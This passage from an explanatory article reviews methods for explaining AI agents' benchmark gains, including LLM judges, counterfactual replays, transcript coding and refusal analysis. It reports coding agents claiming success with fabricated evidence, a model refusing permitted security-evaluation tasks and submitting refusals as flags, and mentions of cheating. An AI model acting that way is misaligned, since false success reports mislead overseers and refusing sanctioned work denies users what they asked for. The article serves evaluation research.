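| Logical reasoning | Errors stayed level, at 6 and 7 | Examples of better code and interpretation |
| Tool use | Poor planning or tool choice went from 4 to 6 | Examples of cleaner calls and edits |
| Reliability | No matching type | Examples that overlap with recovery |

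The paper cites the counts as quantitative evidence only for adapting to mistakes. The scaffold may explain part of even that result. GPT-4's scaffold asked the model for one command at a time. o1's scaffold had the model propose six commands and score each one twice, then ran the command with the best average. Choosing among six commands could break a loop of repeated commands even if the model were no better at recovering from mistakes. METR changed the scaffold because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, abilities that the paper credits for the rise. Running GPT-4 in the newer scaffold would show how much of the fall in repetition came from the model.

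The other counts are hard to interpret because they are shares of a changing total. Suppose an old model fails 80 of 100 tasks and a new one fails 40. If reasoning errors cause 20% of each model's failures, the number of tasks lost to them has halved, from 16 to 8. If abandonment rises from 25% of failures to 50%, each model fails 20 tasks by giving up, so the new model gives up no more often. METR's count of reasoning errors stayed level, which is therefore compatible with much better reasoning. The doubling of abandonment also doesn't show that o1 gave up more readily, especially since its failures came from harder tasks.

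Even the number of tasks lost to each type of failure wouldn't show what produced the new successes. Where GPT-4 got stuck in a loop, o1 may have escaped it and solved the task, or escaped it and given up later, so some of the fall in repetition could reappear as a rise in abandonment. In a January 2026 METR note on time horizons, one of the paper's main authors wrote that the data are insufficient for some secondary and subset analyses. The note doesn't mention the failure counts, but 63 runs are a small sample for explaining a six-year trend.

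### Reading the tasks that only the new model solves

A better comparison uses tasks that the old model fails and the new one solves. Reading the two transcripts for each task side by side shows where they diverge, and using the same tasks for both models controls for task difficulty.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) sorted failed runs by cause for an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, before and after reinforcement learning. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 requests for new features, the model solved 26.5% of tasks before training and 43.4% after, using the same scaffold. Most of the failed runs before training came close to passing. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed runs broke no existing behaviour that the tests covered.

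On the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the untrained model repeatedly made four kinds of mistakes. It dropped a requirement, tested only cases that its code already handled, broke something that used to work, or checked its result against an unverified assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the same tasks. This comparison comes much closer to explaining the gain than a count of each model's remaining failures. However, the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and those tasks reward avoiding the same four mistakes. It would therefore be useful to have the runs checked by readers who don't know which model produced them.

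Luck also creates tasks that only one model solves. If an agent solves each of 20 tasks half the time, two runs of that agent will produce about five tasks that only the second run solves, and a reader could easily invent reasons for them. Each model should attempt every task several times so that the evaluator can select tasks where the success rates differ widely. Reading the tasks that only the old model solves would show which of the new model's apparent advantages the old model sometimes has too.

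### Language models as labellers

People can't read thousands of transcripts, so many researchers have a language model, called a judge, assign the labels. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the judge receives the bug report, the files the human fix changed, the agent's patch and the end of the transcript. It then names the earliest stage the agent got wrong: finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch or verifying it.

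When the researchers limited a Mistral agent to a shell, its pass rate fell by 23.2 points, and the share of its failures in which it didn't find the file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. They conclude that most of the drop came from runs that failed before the repair, and the arithmetic supports this. If the agent had previously failed 40 of 100 tasks, for example, failures to find the file would have risen from about 6 to 26, which is 20 of the 23 extra failures.

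Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with people's on runs that weren't used to write its instructions. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the kappa between two rounds of human labels was 0.66, and between the judge and the final human labels on 182 runs it was 0.51. Agreement also depended on how the judge's instructions were worded. For failures caused by running out of time, kappa was 0.48 with the original definition but 0 with a longer instruction to prioritize that label, because the judge then never chose it.

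Two model judges can disagree with each other as much as a model judge disagrees with a person. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared the failure types chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found kappas from 0.23 to 0.64 across six kinds of task. Human experts had to settle the conflicts.

Judges seem even worse at naming the exact step where a run went wrong. On the TRAIL transcripts, Naagarajan and Streif found that GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of cases and never named the exact step. High accuracy on other datasets can be misleading. In several groups of customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most agents had given up and the labels marked the point where they did.

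A judge also shouldn't rely on the agent's closing summary. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), command-line coding agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs.

Labelling errors can hide a real change. Let *s* be the share of true cases that the judge detects and *f* the share of other failures that it wrongly gives the same label. If the true share is *t*, the judge will report

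*o* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

With a true positive rate *s* of 70% and a false positive rate *f* of 10%, a true fall from 40% to 5% appears as a fall from 34% to 13%. The evaluator can recover the true share *t* from the observed share *o* with *t* = (*o* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), as long as human labels give good estimates of *s* and *f* for each model separately.

Fixed rules can sort failed runs without a judge. Yang, Lieret and colleagues sorted failures by how the run ended, whether the agent had run any tests, and whether it had changed every source file that the human fix changed. The rules always give the same label for the same run, but a label such as "incorrect edit" shows only where the agent failed, not why.

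### Restarting a failed run to test a cause

Even a careful reader of a transcript may blame a failure on an earlier mistake that didn't cause it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about causes need an experiment. The evaluator restores the run to just before the suspected mistake, changes only that step, and lets the same agent continue.

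The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the experiment needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replay the original action from the same point and calculate

effect = (successes with the corrected step − successes with the original step)/*k*,

where *k* is the number of continuations of each kind. They use five. For a single failed run, four successes against none would be fairly convincing (a probability of about 5% if the correction made no difference), but three against none would not (17%). On 62 failures in simulated office work, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points by choosing one step and replacing its action. An effective correction doesn't have to be at the original mistake, though, since a later action can sometimes repair the damage.

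Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, ran a similar experiment on software repair. They restored failed runs on SWE-bench Verified to the last recorded reasoning step before the agent first edited the source code. The agent then continued with its remaining budget and one of several kinds of help:

| Help on restarting | Qwen3-Coder: 223 failures | Devstral-Small: 174 failures |
|---|---|---|
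| None | 4.0% solved | 8.0% solved |
| A prompt to reconsider its last reasoning | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| A repair plan from the agent's own model | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| A repair plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| A repair plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% | 30.5% |

The best plans fixed another 31% of Qwen3-Coder's failures beyond those fixed by restarting alone. Telling the agent that its reasoning might be wrong did little, so these agents seem to have needed a better idea more than a reason to look for one. The result suggests that poor understanding of the repair causes some failures, but a plan corrects several things at once: the likely fault, the code to change and the intended fix. Because the benchmark is public, GPT-5.6 Sol may also have remembered some of the fixes, so the experiment needs to be repeated on new tasks.

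Patel and colleagues gave the same plans to a fresh Qwen3-Coder agent with a full budget, and it solved 81 tasks that had previously failed, compared with 79 when the agent continued its old run. The earlier exploration therefore doesn't seem to have held the agent back. Resuming a run can also make it fail. When they resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded, without giving any help, 10 failed.

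If a correction doesn't rescue the run, the suspected mistake may still have mattered, because the agent may have ignored the advice. In *Wink* (2026), this was the most common reason that coding agents failed to recover, at 37% of the cases examined. Replacing the action itself avoids this problem. An evaluator who doesn't know the right action can use the method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which has the model choose again at the same step and measures how the outcomes change. Its researchers have validated the method only on synthetic examples.

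Many failures may have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 198 failed repair runs and applied the human fix after each step. Only 7.6% of the runs reached a point after which the fix no longer made the tests pass. The figure was 52.4% when they instead counted a run as lost once the fix could no longer be applied to the edited files. Most of these agents could still have succeeded late in the run, so they failed because they never found the fix rather than because of one irreversible mistake.

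The restored state also has to match the original, including files, running programs and sources of randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 test states in which tools sometimes failed at random. With a 20% failure rate, 20 of the 24 continued differently from the original run, although the restored copies all matched one another. Saving the position of the random-number generator removed the differences. For a CTF, the evaluator would also have to restore the target server, because an earlier attack may have changed it.

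To explain a rise in scores, an evaluator could take the tasks that only the new model solves and restart the old model's failed runs just before the suspected mistake. The new model would choose one action, and the old model would then finish the task. If that one action is often enough for the old model to succeed, the skill behind it probably accounts for much of the gain on those tasks. If the old model soon fails again, the new model's advantage is probably spread over many steps.

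## Comparing behaviour across thousands of transcripts

Restarting failed runs gives strong evidence about causes, but each failure needs many new runs. Reading transcripts is also slow, and METR's failure labels covered only 63 runs. To study thousands of runs, researchers use a program to reduce each transcript to a sequence of codes, then compare the codes of successful and failed runs. Large samples can reveal patterns that a reader would miss, but even a very clear pattern may have nothing to do with why agents succeed.

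### Turning a transcript into data

Mehtiyev and Assunção gave every step in their 9,374 software transcripts one of 13 codes. Each code combines what the agent did with how the computer responded.

| Activity | What the codes distinguish |
|---|---|
| Reading | Browsing a whole file, reading chosen lines, searching |
| Editing | A clean edit, an edit that causes a syntax error, an edit that causes an import error, another edit to the same file |
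| Testing | A test that passes, a test that fails, a program that crashes, a script that reproduces the bug |
| Other | Installing software, and everything else, such as submitting |

The calendar repair would become roughly "search, browse, reproduce, clean edit, reproduce, submit". A researcher can use such sequences to calculate how long each run was, when the agent first edited the code and what share of its steps went to testing.

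Fixed rules assign the codes, so the same step always gets the same code, but the rules cover only what their author expected. An edit is easier to detect when the scaffold has an edit command than when the edit is inside a long shell command. Dan and colleagues checked their step classifier by hand and found it right for 147 of 150 commands, yet it still missed some edits to test files in mini-swe-agent, which has only a shell. An apparent difference in behaviour between two scaffolds may therefore arise because the rules classify one scaffold's steps more accurately than the other's.

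### Whether security agents attempted the task

AISI used similar methods to find out whether its agents had really tried to solve their tasks. It ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 private CTFs, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each agent could use a shell, Python, a disassembler, a decompiler and a tool for submitting flags, and had a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue.

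The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. That was two to four times as many as the models from early 2024 solved.

The lengths of the transcripts revealed a serious problem with one model, B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted these refusals as flags, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

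AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off its developer's policy detector in 30%. The full study attributes both figures to a single agent, B5, and describes B4's refusals as a separate and larger problem.

How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model solves every task 20% of the time when it tries. With ten real attempts per task, it solves 89% of tasks at least once. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, this drops only to 78%, because most tasks still get several real attempts. If it instead refuses every attempt on 30% of the tasks, the score drops to 62%. Slight evidence suggests that B4's refusals were concentrated on particular tasks in this way. AISI plotted one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model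 had solved, and on seven of them B4 hardly used the shell or Python.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts as failures in the pass rate and reports the refusal rate beside it. But its text detector flags a message as a refusal only if the message contains no tool call, so the detector would have missed the refusals that B4 entered with the submission tool. Lists of phrases can also miss models that give up in different words. In the joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's failed CTF attempts contained phrases such as "officially give up", while another model used neutral words such as "session" and "exit".

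Some of AISI's older models stopped working partway through without refusing. Models B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. In between 20% and 60% of their messages, they said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. A1 also wrote long farewells, one of which began "My dearest friend" and blamed the failure on missing program files. An evaluator should check a claim like that, since the files may really be missing.

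AISI found these messages by having GPT-4.1 examine one message for one statement at a time, which was more reliable than giving it a whole transcript. AISI checked some of the labels by hand but didn't measure their accuracy.

The study also found that setting reasoning to "high" didn't always produce much hidden reasoning. AISI used that setting for every model that offered it. B4 and B5 wrote about as much hidden reasoning as ordinary output, but A3 and A4 wrote very little. A4 and B5 still had the top scores, so a model didn't need to use a separate reasoning mode heavily to score well on these tasks. AISI noticed that A2, A3 and A4 also wrote reasoning into comments in their Python scripts, where a count of reasoning tokens wouldn't include it.

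### How much of the gain came from staying engaged

If a model engages with a share *e* of its attempts and solves a share *s* of those, its pass rate is

*p* = *es*.

For example, suppose an old model engages with the task in half of its attempts and solves 20% of those, while a new model engages in all of its attempts and solves 40%. The pass rate rises from 10% to 40%. Engagement and skill each doubled, but someone who saw only the scores would think skill had quadrupled.

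AISI says it can't tell from its data whether the models would have solved more tasks if it had fixed the refusals and missing tool calls, though it thinks B4 might have scored much higher. Engagement is unlikely to explain the whole rise. For it to do so, the oldest models would have had to give up in all ten attempts on half to three quarters of the tasks that the newest models solved, despite being able to solve every task they gave up on.

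Models can also give up because they lack skill. These models usually stopped after an initial attempt, and their long messages became more common as the run went on, as one would expect if they had no other approaches to try. When Cheng and colleagues urged older models to continue on their exploit benchmark, none produced a complete exploit. AISI could run a similar test by rewriting its instructions and "continue" messages for the old models and running them again.

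Developer A's models are easier to compare. Scores rose steadily with release date from A2 to A4, and better engagement can't explain much of that gain because all three models called tools reliably. For developer B, the refusals make the step from B3 to B4 look too small and the step from B4 to B5 too large.

### Why failed runs can be both longer and shorter

Persistence is harder to judge on software tasks, where researchers often use the length of a run as a sign of trouble. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared run lengths in two ways and got opposite results.

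They first compared each agent's successes with its own failures. For all 19 agents, the failed runs were longer on average, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. The successful runs averaged 44.0 steps, against 39.6 for the failed runs, and were longer on 263 of these tasks.

Both can be true. In an invented example, a thorough agent and a hasty agent each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones.

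| | Easy tasks: steps per run | Easy tasks: solved | Hard tasks: steps per run | Hard tasks: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent | 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Hasty agent | 20 | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The thorough agent's failed runs average 57 steps and its successful runs 47, because most of its failures are on hard tasks, where its runs are long. The hasty agent has the same pattern, with averages of 34 steps for failures and 23 for successes. Comparing runs within each agent therefore suggests that longer runs are more likely to fail.

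On the easy tasks, successful runs average 32 steps and failed runs 24, because most of the successes belong to the thorough agent, which always takes longer. On the hard tasks, successful runs average 57 steps and failed runs 47. Comparing runs within each group of tasks therefore suggests that longer runs are more likely to succeed.

In this example, the length of a run has no effect on its outcome. At each level of difficulty, an agent takes the same number of steps whether it succeeds or fails. The first comparison confounds length with the difficulty of the task, and the second confounds it with the ability of the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data fit the explanation of the first comparison well, since all their agents took more steps on harder tasks.

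Comparing transcripts with both the agent and the task held fixed requires running each agent on the same task more than once. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenHands, each four times on every task in SWE-bench Verified, and ranked the four runs by cost. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

| Source | What stays the same | Result |
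|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Agent | Failed runs have 14% to 112% more steps |
| Dan and colleagues | Agent | The median failed run writes 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Task | Successful runs have more steps (44.0 against 39.6) |
| *SWE-Marathon* | Task | 11.3% of the runs with the lowest token use pass, against 8.3% of those with the highest |
| Bai and colleagues | Agent and task | Success rises slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levels off |

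*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, compares the 20% of runs that used the fewest tokens on each task with the 20% that used the most. Its result is in the opposite direction to Mehtiyev and Assunção's, but it counts tokens instead of steps. Token use also depends heavily on the scaffold, so ranking runs by tokens partly ranks the scaffolds.

Dan and colleagues conclude from their figures that failing runs keep going rather than give up. Their comparison has the same weakness as Mehtiyev and Assunção's first one, because failures come more often from hard tasks. Even so, it makes giving up early an unlikely explanation for most failures of the three open models they tested, which are much newer than AISI's early ones.

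The most useful of these results, from Bai and colleagues, suggests that transcript length matters little once the agent and task are fixed. In the most expensive runs, agents also did much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Even here, cause and effect are hard to separate, since an agent may run for longer because its attempt is going badly. The problem is worse in CTFs, where a run normally ends as soon as the agent finds the flag. This is partly why short transcripts in AISI's data tended to be successes.

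### Habits that go with success

Since length is a poor guide, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at what agents did with their steps. They compared three averages for each agent with its pass rate.

| Habit | Correlation with pass rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 | 0.33 to 0.87 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.50 |
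| Spending more of the run on testing | +0.50 | 0.06 to 0.78 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that ranking the agents by the habit gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate, and 0 would mean no relationship. The intervals are wide because each agent counts as one point, so the sample size is 19, not 9,374. They are probably still too narrow, since 12 of the 19 agents use either SWE-agent or OpenHands and several share a model. The first two habits are also nearly the same, because an agent that edits late can't have spent many of its first ten steps editing.

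Two 32-step runs on the same task in the astronomy library Astropy illustrate the correlations. Kimi K2 read through the code, tried several patches that failed, and finally passed a test. GPT-4 started editing the code immediately, then alternated between new edits and crashes until the run ended.

Reading first might not have helped GPT-4, because the stronger models in the data differ from it in many ways. They write better code and make fewer editing errors. Better training may have given them both these skills and the habit of reading before editing, so the two would go together even if the habit did nothing.

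Comparing runs by the same agent might separate the effect of a habit from the effect of the agent's other traits, but the agents hardly varied their habits. Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at step one however complex the fix was, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited for nine or ten steps. At every level of complexity, strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on testing, and weak ones spent 12% to 19%. An agent's habits are therefore nearly enough to identify it, so we can't tell from the correlations whether a habit or something else about the agent raised its score.

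Success could also cause agents to test more. An agent that writes a good patch early can spend the rest of the run testing, while one that keeps breaking the code has to spend its steps on repairs. Testing would then take up a larger share of successful agents' runs even if no test led to a better patch.

One clear exception is the scaffold Trae with the model Doubao, which solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that its model can write correct patches without tests. Their rules may also have failed to recognise how this agent ran its tests. Reading a few of its transcripts could settle this.

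*Failure as a Process* cites a study called AgentLens, which found that many passing runs succeeded through brittle trial and error. The habits associated with passing may therefore include some that aren't worth teaching.

### Testing after the last edit

Dan and colleagues found that runs in which the agent tested its code after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This held within each of the three models they studied, so differences between models can't explain it. They also held the scaffold, programming language and length of the run constant. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of success to 67%, or a 90% chance to 95%.

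However, the final test can't have improved the patch, because the agent changed nothing afterwards. If the test had failed, the agent would probably have edited the code again, and the run would no longer count as one with a test after the last edit. So in most runs that end with a test, the agent was satisfied with the result. Runs that end with an edit include those that reached the 50-minute limit in the middle of a repair. Ending with a test is a good predictor of a correct patch, but the finding doesn't show that making an agent test once more would double its odds.

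### Changing how much agents test

Finding out whether testing helps requires an experiment that changes how much agents test. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, started from runs of six models in mini-swe-agent, where the model decides whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then told two models that could have written more tests to do so, told two that usually wrote tests not to, and repeated all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

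| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which it changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write them | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write them | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 points |

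None of the changes in score is significant. Averaged over the four models, the runs with more test files scored less than 1 point higher. The effect on token use was much clearer. Without the test files, Kimi read 49% fewer tokens and DeepSeek 33% fewer. But the intervals for these two models include a loss of about 6 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that the tests were useless.

GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks in total, but 27 tasks went from failure to success and another 27 from success to failure. Reading only the pairs of transcripts for the tasks that improved would have been misleading.

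Looking only at the tasks where a model obeyed the instruction would also be misleading, because selecting tasks by what the agent did brings back the problem the experiment was meant to avoid. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 successes and gained 28, a split that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. But that group leaves out the tasks where DeepSeek hadn't written tests in the first place, and on those it gained a net ten successes.

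The experiment has other limits. It varied only one kind of testing, since agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's own tests or make quick checks from the command line. Some of the original runs also used a different release of the scaffold or a different route to the model, and each task had only one run under each prompt.

The quality of the tests seems to matter more than their number. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) replaced mini-swe-agent's own attempt to reproduce the bug with tests from three specialised generators, and the agent solved fewer tasks with each of them. Some generated tests were wrong and misled the agent. Others were valid but covered only part of the problem, so the agent could stop at a partial fix. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) gave two agents a small, relevant selection of the project's existing tests, and they solved 8.0%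 and 9.4% more tasks, both significant gains. These results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that agents benefit greatly from the correct tests, and they may explain why telling an agent to write more of its own tests achieves so little.

### Whether properties of a task predict success

Another way to look for causes is to compare tasks instead of runs. Agents do better on some tasks than we would expect from how long those tasks take people. Researchers have suggested that this may happen when agents can easily check their progress, when the task resembles their training, or when it requires no new ideas. An analysis from 2026 tested about 25 such properties on METR's time-horizon tasks and found almost no clear predictors.

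Its author placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to score the task on each property, usually as yes or no. The author left out METR's shortest tasks, which recent models nearly always solve. For each remaining task, the analysis compared the actual success rates of four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus) with the rates that their time-horizon curves predict:

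advantage = average of (actual success rate − predicted success rate).

For example, if a task is as long as a model's 50% horizon and the model solves it in five of six runs, the model's advantage on that task is 33 points. If easy checking helps agents, their average advantage should be higher on tasks that allow it than on tasks that don't.

The three properties the author named in advance as the most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what the author expected. Only one of the other properties, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. Few properties reached significance, even without a correction for testing so many at once.

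The author still believes that agents are unusually strong on certain kinds of task, and gives several reasons why the analysis may have missed the pattern:

- **The tasks are too similar.** Nearly all are software problems that a program can grade, so they may not differ enough on the properties that matter.
- **The property scores are crude.** Some definitions were vague, a yes or no loses detail, and GPT-5.4 didn't see the reference solutions. The author checked only a limited number of its scores.
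- **The measure of advantage is noisy.** It depends on imperfect estimates of human time and on the shape of the fitted curve. Cheating counts as failure even when the model could have solved the task honestly.
- **The causes may be tangled together.** Several properties may matter at once and tend to occur in the same tasks, or the list may have left out the most important one.

The margins of error are so wide that the result is only weak evidence against any one of these explanations, but METR's data offer little support for them so far. The author guesses that agents do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small, measurable steps.

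The analysis also shows only where recent models do well, which may not be where they improved most. To study the improvement, researchers could calculate each task's advantage for an old model and a new one, then test which task properties predict the change. The best tasks would be ones the old model sometimes solves and the new one sometimes fails, since neither score would then be at its limit.
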